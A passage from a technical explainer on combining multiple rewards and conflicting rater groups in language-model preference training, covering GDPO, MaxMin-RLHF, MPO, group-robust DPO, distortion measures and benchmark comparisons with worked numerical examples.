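Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 10 makes GRPO favour the refusal, while GDPO is unaffected. The first row also illustrates a problem described in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026). When one reward rises as another falls, their sum varies little, and dividing by its small standard deviation can turn noise into a strong signal. In that row, a lead of half a point becomes a signal difference of 1.73.

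GDPO also ranks the full answer above the refusal, whereas GRPO scores them equally, but only because helpfulness happens to vary slightly less in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO always gives two responses in a group the same signal if their weighted sums match, and presents this as lost information. But if the weights reflect what the developer wants, the two responses are equally good. Separate normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every answer to a prompt is almost equally harmless, the tiny gaps between them count as much as large gaps elsewhere.

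Adding rewards first can work when they share a scale. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged four scores, each between 0 and 1, including safety and politeness, and trained with GRPO. All four scores improved for their smallest model, and safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70.

Liu and colleagues used GDPO and GRPO separately to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves the difference between one point and two in the earlier example, but the model trained this way never learned the format.

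They also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the AIME competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

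GDPO did better on both measures under each reward design, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the other mathematics benchmarks. All these rewards come from checks that a program can run, so the results may not carry over to learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness.

Bao and colleagues' objection to weighted sums also applies to GDPO. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that GDPO can still reinforce a response that violates a safety rule if the response's other rewards are high enough. *CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects for correlated rewards. Developers can combine this correction with GDPO, but the paper does not claim that the combination is always better.

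Rewards on the same scale can still differ in difficulty. Writing a short answer is easier than writing a correct one, and in the mathematics experiments both methods learned brevity first, which lowered accuracy. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. The percentages in a MAESTRO prompt are also weights on rewards, so they could mislead users in the same way. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the length weight had a more predictable effect, and the share of overlong answers rose steadily as they lowered it from 1 to 0.25.

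## Training for the worst-off group (MaxMin-RLHF)

The multi-objective methods so far rely on knowing which objective each comparison is about. In many datasets the conflict is between people, and nobody records it. Suppose that 80% of the raters in the running example judge by helpfulness and 20% by harmlessness, and that all their comparisons train one reward model. If raters compare every pair equally often, the model learns rewards of about 1.05 for the full answer, 0.61 for the cautious answer and 0 for the refusal. RLHF on these rewards with β = 1 gives a policy of (0.656, 0.253, 0.092). By the helpfulness raters' standards, this policy scores 1.56, up from 1.30 for the reference model. By the harmlessness raters' standards, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.56, so they would have been better off without preference training.

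### A reward model as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each of the other responses. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score.

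Suppose 60% of raters rank the full answer first, the cautious answer second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. The table shows the share of comparisons each response wins.

| | A: full answer | B: cautious answer | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The 60% claim to prefer refusals to cautious answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

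When raters answer honestly, the cautious answer wins even though most raters prefer the full one, because everybody prefers the cautious answer to a refusal. Pooling therefore doesn't always favour the majority. The second row shows that the larger group can get its first choice by lying about its second and third, a weakness of the Borda count that voting theorists have long known.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives a few students of information they badly need. In their model, each rater always picks the response they value more, so the data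 don't show how strongly they prefer it. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. They also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They treated the two sets of instructions in HH-RLHF as a hidden disagreement and tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, reflecting how much raters might disagree. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

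### How much a minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, link a group's loss to its share of the data. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the comparisons and $p_u$ the probability that its members prefer one response to another. The pooled probability is the average $p=\sum_u\eta_u p_u$. With two groups, $u$ and $v$, this means

$$p-p_u=(1-\eta_u)(p_v-p_u)$$

For group $u$, the error in the pooled preference rate is the other group's share times the disagreement between the two groups. In the 80/20 example, the harmlessness group favours the full answer over the refusal in 12% of its verdicts, but the pooled figure is 73%.

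Chakraborty and colleagues carry this reasoning over to rewards and then to policies. They define a group's alignment gap as its shortfall from the policy trained for that group alone, measured by reward minus the KL penalty. Their theorem says that

$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and the constant depends on the reward model and the policy. The proof sketch squares the error in the rewards, which suggests a factor of $(1-\eta_u)^2$ instead. The running example is closer to the squared version: the gaps are 0.05 for the majority and 0.70 for the minority, a ratio of 14, where the theorem's factor gives 4 and its square gives 16.

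The paper calls this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But if two groups have different best policies, no single policy can close both gaps, however many reward models a developer trains, so the developer can only choose how much each group loses.

### The algorithm

MaxMin-RLHF follows the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can for whoever is worst off. It looks for the policy that solves

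$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. The groups are usually unknown, so the first stage finds them with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some of the information is missing:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that rater's verdicts. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
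3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose a rater makes two comparisons, preferring the full answer to the cautious answer in one and to the refusal in the other. The helpfulness model gives this pair of choices a probability of 0.64 and the harmlessness model gives it 0.02, so the method assigns the rater to the helpfulness group. The method requires records of which comparisons came from the same person, and it could easily put a rater who made only one or two comparisons in the wrong group.

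In the second stage, the algorithm computes each group's average reward under the current policy, takes a PPO step on the reward of the group with the lowest average, and repeats. In the running example, the harmlessness group starts lower, so training begins with its reward and switches to the other group's reward whenever that group's average is lower. The best policy is the same one RMOD finds when each block is a whole response, and its helpfulness weight is about 0.35.

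| Policy, β = 1 | Reward: helpfulness group | Reward: harmlessness group | Average over raters, 80/20 | Gap: helpfulness group | Gap: harmlessness group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| One pooled reward model | 1.56 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Equal objective weights | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

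The max-min policy does not depend on the size of the groups. It would be the same if the harmlessness group were 1% of raters.

### The original experiments

The experiments used models that are now very old. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority (80%) that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced reviews that were positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. This was an easy test, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

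The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated raters from three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. The table shows how accurately a pooled reward model predicted each group's verdicts for the first pair. It also shows how often the trained policies beat the original model, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over all three pairs.

| Training (majority : minority) | Accuracy: majority | Accuracy: minority | Win rate: majority | Win rate: minority |
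|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The accuracy figures support the theory. Once the majority was twice the size of the minority, the pooled model predicted the minority's verdicts slightly less accurately than guessing would. The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF is weaker. The method appears to have learned from evenly split groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where it leads by 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. With 50 test prompts for each pair of groups, each average has a standard error of about four points.

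Expectation-maximisation placed every simulated rater in the right group by the fourth round. Real groups may be harder to separate. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and grouped them by the content and length of the answers they chose. The clusters scored 0.44 for agreement with the true groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate reward models still predicted 67.9% of verdicts, compared with 46.9% for a pooled model. The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the result shows the harm of pooling conflicting preferences more than the harm of being outnumbered.

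### When the minority is very small

MaxMin-RLHF gives a small group full weight during training, but it has to learn what that group wants from the group's own comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that under MaxMin-RLHF the two groups did about equally well only once the minority share reached around 20%. Below that, the policy was optimising a poorly estimated reward.

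Their remedy assumes that the groups have some tastes in common. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features that a language model computes for a response, the reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top B\,w_u$$

The matrix $B$, trained on data from all raters, picks out a small number of traits. Each group then needs only its own short list of weights, $w_u$, for how much it values each trait. The remaining steps follow MaxMin-RLHF.

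The next table shows the minority's average score on two tasks. On film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment and some brevity. On GSM8K, both groups gave a little weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones.

| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | GSM8K: MaxMin | GSM8K: SharedRep |
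|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny, as expected. On GSM8K, MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep at minority shares of 15% and 20%, perhaps because the groups had little in common and the minority had enough data of its own. However, SharedRep's score fell as the minority's data grew, which the theory does not predict, and MaxMin-RLHF's score varied irregularly. Both methods scored far below a max-min policy trained on the true rewards, which reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on GSM8K.

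The error bound given by Mukherjee and colleagues is also too strong. For every group, it shrinks as the *whole* dataset grows, even though a group's weights $w_u$ can be learned only from that group's own comparisons. The bound would be the same even for a group that had supplied a single comparison.

### Who counts as worst off?

Like RMOD, MaxMin-RLHF is sensitive to each reward's zero point, which preference data do not determine. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can therefore change which group counts as worst off.

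Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, address this problem and the cost of reinforcement learning together. They start from a policy already trained for each group and subtract from each reward the constant that DPO leaves out:

$$\tilde r_u(x,y)=r_u(x,y)-\beta\log Z_u(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Adding a constant to $r_u$ now makes no difference. With these rewards, a group's average reward minus the KL penalty equals the negative of its alignment gap, so the max-min policy minimises the largest gap. In the running example, this gives the helpfulness group a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.35. The average rewards are 1.26 and 0.92, and both gaps are 0.29. MPO therefore compares groups by how much each has given up relative to what it could have had, rather than by how much each has, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

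The solution is again MOD's weighted geometric mean of the trained policies. To find the weights, Wang and colleagues show that a developer only needs to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\sum_y\prod_u\pi_u(y\mid x)^{w_u}\right]$$

The algorithm samples responses from the reference model, estimates how this quantity changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights in small steps. Like MOD, it requires no further language model training but must keep all the policies in memory. Adding a group requires finding new weights.

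MPO was tested on HH-RLHF with Qwen 2.5-7B, using helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in place of groups. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates against the reference model, judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO ranked first both times, but at β = 0.1 all three methods left at least one objective worse than before training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixing rule, because MPO's policies came from DPO while MaxMin-RLHF used public reward models on a different scale.

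### The case for averages

MaxMin-RLHF uses an explicit rule for combining preferences, so people can debate it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as an advantage over a pooled reward model, which also applies a rule but leaves it implicit. The obvious objection to the max-min rule is that helping the worst-off group can make the result worse for other raters. In the 80/20 example, it lowers the average over all raters from 1.21 to 1.10, so the typical rater would prefer the untrained model. A small group with unusual or hostile tastes could make the result worse for everyone else in the same way.

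Someone who prefers averages still has reason to worry about RLHF, because it does not reliably maximise them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average a method actually achieves, in the worst case. Each user values responses between 0 and 1 and picks the better of two with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,(u_1-u_2))$, where $\kappa$ says how consistently people choose what they value more. They prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

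$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.5 at $\kappa=5$. The proof balances a few people who care a lot against many who care a little. With $\kappa=5$, suppose 20% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50/50, although the first response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08.

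RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do much worse. Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, again with $\kappa=5$, and that 97% of users value them at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. If the data nearly always compare X and Y with Z, X wins 3.2% of its comparisons and Y wins 3.6%, so the reward model ranks Y above X. This would not matter if the policy could move to Z. But if the reference model almost never gives Z, the KL penalty keeps the policy choosing between X and Y, and it picks Y, with an average utility of 0.03 instead of 0.19. If asked to choose between X and Y directly, 71% of users would have chosen X. In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

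Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, whose distortion matches the theoretical minimum. It drops the single reward and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. A later result weakens the case against RLHF. According to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Kazusato Oko and colleagues proved in 2026 that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$ if the compared responses come from the reference model and the developer caps extreme rewards. The failure with X, Y and Z occurs only if the compared responses don't come from the reference model.

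Brodkey and colleagues object to worst-case training for a different reason. Lowering the highest group loss, as group-robust DPO does with the DPO loss, can leave other groups far from their own best result. The same happens with rewards in the running example, where MaxMin-RLHF leaves the helpfulness group with a gap of 0.50. Their method, GLHF, gives different groups different answers, which requires a service to know something about its users. It learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input, and it compares each group's result with the best single policy for that group.

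They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The groups overlapped and included divisions by age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so learning from the pooled population was worse for the worst-off group than not learning, this time with real people's tastes.

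Separate answers work well for coffee because one customer's choice doesn't affect what the others drink. In the running example, separate answers would raise the two groups' rewards to 1.74 and 1.50. But a person who wants the model to refuse questions about dangerous chemicals may worry about what it tells other people, which a personal setting would not address.

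## Reweighting groups without a reward model (group-robust DPO)

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group, followed by reinforcement learning. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same worst-case principle directly to the DPO loss. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name, so it is called group-robust DPO here.) Each preference pair carries a label for the group its rater belongs to. If $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the pairs from group $g$, training solves

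$$\min_\pi\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)=\min_\pi\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where the group weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the largest loss. The idea comes from group distributionally robust optimisation, which *TPO* (2026) credits to Sagawa and colleagues (2020).

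The DPO loss does not depend on each reward's zero point, so the method avoids that weakness of MaxMin-RLHF. However, the group with the highest loss is the one whose preferences the policy predicts worst, which is not necessarily the group that gets the worst answers.

### Two updates with two groups

The algorithm alternates between the weights and the policy. With $N$ pairs in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, each step works as follows:

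1. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss $l$.
2. Multiply the weight of that pair's group by $e^{\eta N l/N_g}$, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws pairs from a small group. (The paper writes $l$ as $\log\sigma$, which is negative and would shrink the weights of high-loss groups. The method needs $-\log\sigma$.)

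This example reuses the full answer and the refusal from the running example, with 80% helpfulness raters and 20% harmlessness raters, each group choosing its favourite 88% of the time. Ordinary DPO on the pooled data learns a reward gap of 0.99 in favour of the full answer. The table starts from that gap, with equal group weights, η = 0.5 and a step size of 1 for the reward gap. For simplicity, each step uses each group's average loss instead of one random pair.

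| | Loss: helpfulness group | Loss: harmlessness group | New weights | New reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.434 | 1.186 | 0.407, 0.593 | 0.69 |
| Step 2 | 0.489 | 1.013 | 0.346, 0.654 | 0.40 |

In the first step, the weights become $0.5e^{0.217}=0.621$ and $0.5e^{0.593}=0.905$, which rescale to 0.407 and 0.593. Under these weights, the groups together prefer the full answer 43% of the time, but the policy implies 73%, so the reward gap falls by the difference, 0.30. If the updates continue, the gap settles at zero and both groups have a loss of 0.693. The trained policy then has the same odds between the two answers as the reference model.

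Ramesh and colleagues also put the group label in the prompt, so the policy can learn a gap of 2 for one group and −2 for the other, and both losses fall to 0.365. They prove that when prompts carry group labels, maximising the worst group's reward minus the KL penalty has the same solution as ordinary RLHF. Reweighting therefore helps only if the model cannot fit every group equally well, for example because the groups share parameters or some preferences are harder to learn.

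### What the convergence proof covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks, doubling when that share falls from 20% to 5%.

The proof requires a convex loss, which DPO has for log-linear policies. These policies give each response a score that is linear in the parameters, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a language model. The proof does not cover training the other layers. It applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but the paper's algorithm returns the final parameters. The proof also concerns the loss on the training data, not on new comparisons.

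### Opinions from five countries

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues took 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each prompt was a request for the opinion of people in a named country. That country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and a random alternative was the rejected one.

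They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B on the most popular answers. They then compared ordinary and group-robust training with low-rank adapters in all layers. Both versions used the loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

The language-model experiment therefore did not test the DPO loss, and it had no baseline that reweighted countries by the size of their datasets.

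Over five runs, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller spread of losses across countries. The paper gives these results only as plots, with axes marked from 1,600 to 2,000 for worst-group loss and from 70% to 75% for worst-group accuracy, so the accuracy gain is probably a few percentage points. Each country's test set was a tenth of its data, at most 71 questions, so the sampling error on one country's accuracy is at least five points. However, both methods were tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise.

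The algorithm gave most weight to the second and fifth groups. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets. The starting model did worst on these groups, so the method was correcting for difficulty more than for lack of data.

Because the prompt names the country, the experiment tests how well a model predicts five sets of survey answers, not how it handles conflicting preferences about the same response. The training pairs also discard disagreement within each country, since an answer that 45% of Nigerians chose counts the same as one that 95% chose. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead trains a model to match the whole distribution of answers in a population.

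### Hard groups and noisy groups

A group can have a high loss because its preferences are hard to learn or because its labels are noisy. If one group's raters choose at random, no policy can bring that group's average loss below 0.693, whereas a group with 88% agreement can reach 0.365. With losses at these levels and η = 0.5, twenty updates from equal weights would give the random group 96% of the weight. The objective itself has the same problem, because an untrained policy's loss of 0.693 for both groups is already the lowest possible worst-group loss. Minimising the objective therefore doesn't require learning the consistent group's preferences.

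Ramesh and colleagues study unequal difficulty but not noisy labels. In their simulations, one group compares very different options and the other compares similar ones. The simulated raters always pick the option with the higher reward, so a high loss always means there is something left to learn. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as group-robust training when the groups differed only in size, but clearly worse when they also differed in difficulty. In one variant, though, group-robust IPO chose worse options for the worst-off group than IPO did, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

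They also offer a compromise between the average and the worst case:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mu_g$ are fixed weights and χ runs from 0 to 1. In the simulations, a higher χ lowered the worst loss and raised the average loss. The fixed weights would also limit the damage from a noisy group. For example, with two groups, equal $\mu_g$ and χ = 0.5, each group keeps at least a quarter of the weight. A more direct remedy would be to subtract from the group's loss the loss of a model trained for that group alone, much as MPO does with rewards, which would cancel the part of the loss that no policy can remove.

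*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses noise itself, which it argues more data may not remove. Its method, DPO-PRO, estimates how often raters prefer one response to the other, then trains against the worst value within a set chi-squared distance of that estimate. The worst value always favours the response that the policy ranks lower, so the method discourages overconfidence. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels as a limitation of robust DPO. Giving more weight to a group with such labels would only reinforce the errors in the policy.

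### Training on ratings from different social groups

Disagreement within a group also matters, because group-robust DPO gives each group a single average loss. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people, nearly all in the United States or Germany. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses came from a model without safety filters and answered prompts related to gender. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

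Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. The paper describes men as rating responses "18% less toxic", but these percentages come from odds ratios, not differences in average ratings.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The experiment did not test whether women, for example,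 would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

The way researchers combined the ratings mattered more:

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels per response | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three | 0.242 |
| Average and round | One | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | One | 0.158 |
| One rater's verdict | One | 0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | One, for about 15% of responses | 0.039 |

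Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also provided about three times as many training labels. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because it also gives one label per response. It does not preserve disagreement either, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because each response had so few raters. When two raters disagree, or three all give different ratings, the vote is a tie, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. This would explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater's verdict. The poor result for unanimous responses may also be due to having so little data.

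Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no labels by 0.198, so the reduction was 22% larger with five-point ratings than with yes-or-no labels. Ali and colleagues made the coarser labels by converting the five-point ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version. People might have answered differently if asked a yes-or-no question.

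When the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. The participants had not rated the answers that GRPO samples during training, so its result depends heavily on how well the rewards generalised to those answers. Combining the two qualities also weakened DPO's effect on toxicity, which had fallen by 0.243 when the models trained on toxicity alone.

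All this evidence comes from two Western countries and one subject. Conservatives and older people were under-represented. The check on GPT-4o-mini covered only 50 responses, and the model agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

### Where the groups come from

Ramesh and colleagues assume that developers know the groups, and suggest clustering or expert advice when they do not. *A-IPO* (2025) criticises a related method for depending heavily on an accurate division into groups, and group-robust DPO has the same weakness. Suppose the labels in the running example divide raters into men and women, but each group contains the same mix of helpfulness and harmlessness raters. Any policy that answers men and women the same way then has the same loss on both groups. The weights therefore do not change, and training reduces to ordinary DPO, even if the resulting policy fits the harmlessness raters'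 preferences badly.

The ratings collected by Ali and colleagues suggest that real groups can be nearly this mixed. Within each gender, political and ethnic group they trained on, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, so labelling these raters by country would have revealed little about their preferences.

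Grouping people by country can also produce apparent differences when samples are very small. *MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' answers matched the stated preferences of about 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o scored 97.2% for Turkey, 5.6% for Brazil and 0% for Honduras. Liang and colleagues caution that the results describe their sample, not whole nations. All three models' scores for Argentina are multiples of 1/36, which would fit a test of 36 questions. The average participant accounted for 16 questions, so those 36 could come from only two or three people.

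Members of narrower groups may be more alike, but each group has less data. Ali and colleagues had 138 Black participants. Dividing them by gender and three political leanings would leave an average of 23 people and 115 toxicity ratings per group. The more such groups a developer defines, the more likely it is that the group with the highest loss ranks highest by chance.

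## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their developers, who choose the comparison methods and the tests. Several papers now run many multi-objective methods on the same datasets, so readers can check the papers' results against one another. The outcome of a comparison depends partly on how researchers score a whole set of trade-offs between objectives.

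### Scoring a set of trade-offs

Suppose a method offers three trade-offs between two rewards: (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Each point dominates the rectangle between itself and a reference point, here (0, 0). The method's hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. We can calculate it by cutting the area into vertical strips. The strip from 0 to 1 has height 3, the strip from 1 to 2 has height 2 and the strip from 2 to 3 has height 1, so the hypervolume is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

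The choice of reference point can change how methods rank by hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), a single trade-off at (2.4, 2.4) scores 5.76, while the pair (1, 3) and (3, 1) scores 5. Measured from (−1, −1), the pair scores higher, 12 to 11.56. In the MAESTRO experiments, Lee and colleagues placed the reference point slightly below the worst score that any method reached on each objective, so adding one very bad method could change every method's hypervolume, and hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable.

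Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for. Lee and colleagues therefore add three measures. They compute the weighted reward at each requested trade-off, then report its average (the mean inner product), its lowest value, and the gap between its highest and lowest values. The next table shows all four measures for three imaginary models, each given the weights (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0).

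| Trade-offs delivered | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 6 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) | 6 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) every time | 4 | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |

The second model does the opposite of what users want and still gets the highest hypervolume. The third does not use the weights, yet it has the best gap. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the gap measure. Tan and colleagues use different measures, including the spread of the trade-offs, and list the lack of a standard evaluation method as a limitation of the field.

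### What each method costs

In the table, $m$ is the number of objectives (or groups of people) and $n$ is the number of balances between them. Passes are forward passes, and the models in memory are those needed to generate answers. The counts leave out the starting model and any value networks used in training.

| Method | Models trained | Models in memory | Data needed | Passes per token | Can the balance change after training? |
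|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | 1 policy | 1 | Preference pairs | 1 | No |
| χPO | 1 policy | 1 | Preference pairs, ideally from the reference model | 1 | No |
| TDPO | 1 policy | 1 | Preference pairs | 1 | No |
| GenARM | $m$ reward models | $m+1$ | Pairs for each objective | $m+1$ | Yes |
| MODPO | $n$ policies, $m-1$ reward models | 1 per balance offered | Pairs for each objective | 1 | No |
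| Rewarded soups | $m$ policies, $m$ reward models | 1 after merging | Prompts and pairs for each objective | 1 | Yes, by merging again |
| MOD | $m$ policies | $m$ | Pairs for each objective | $m$ | Yes |
| MAESTRO | 1 policy, $m$ reward models | 1 | Prompts and pairs for each objective | 1 | Yes, in the prompt |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 1 policy, $m$ reward models | 1 | Pairs labelled by rater | 1 | No |
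| Group-robust DPO | 1 policy | 1 | Pairs labelled by group | 1 | No |

(MOD also needs $m$ reward models if PPO trains its specialists.)

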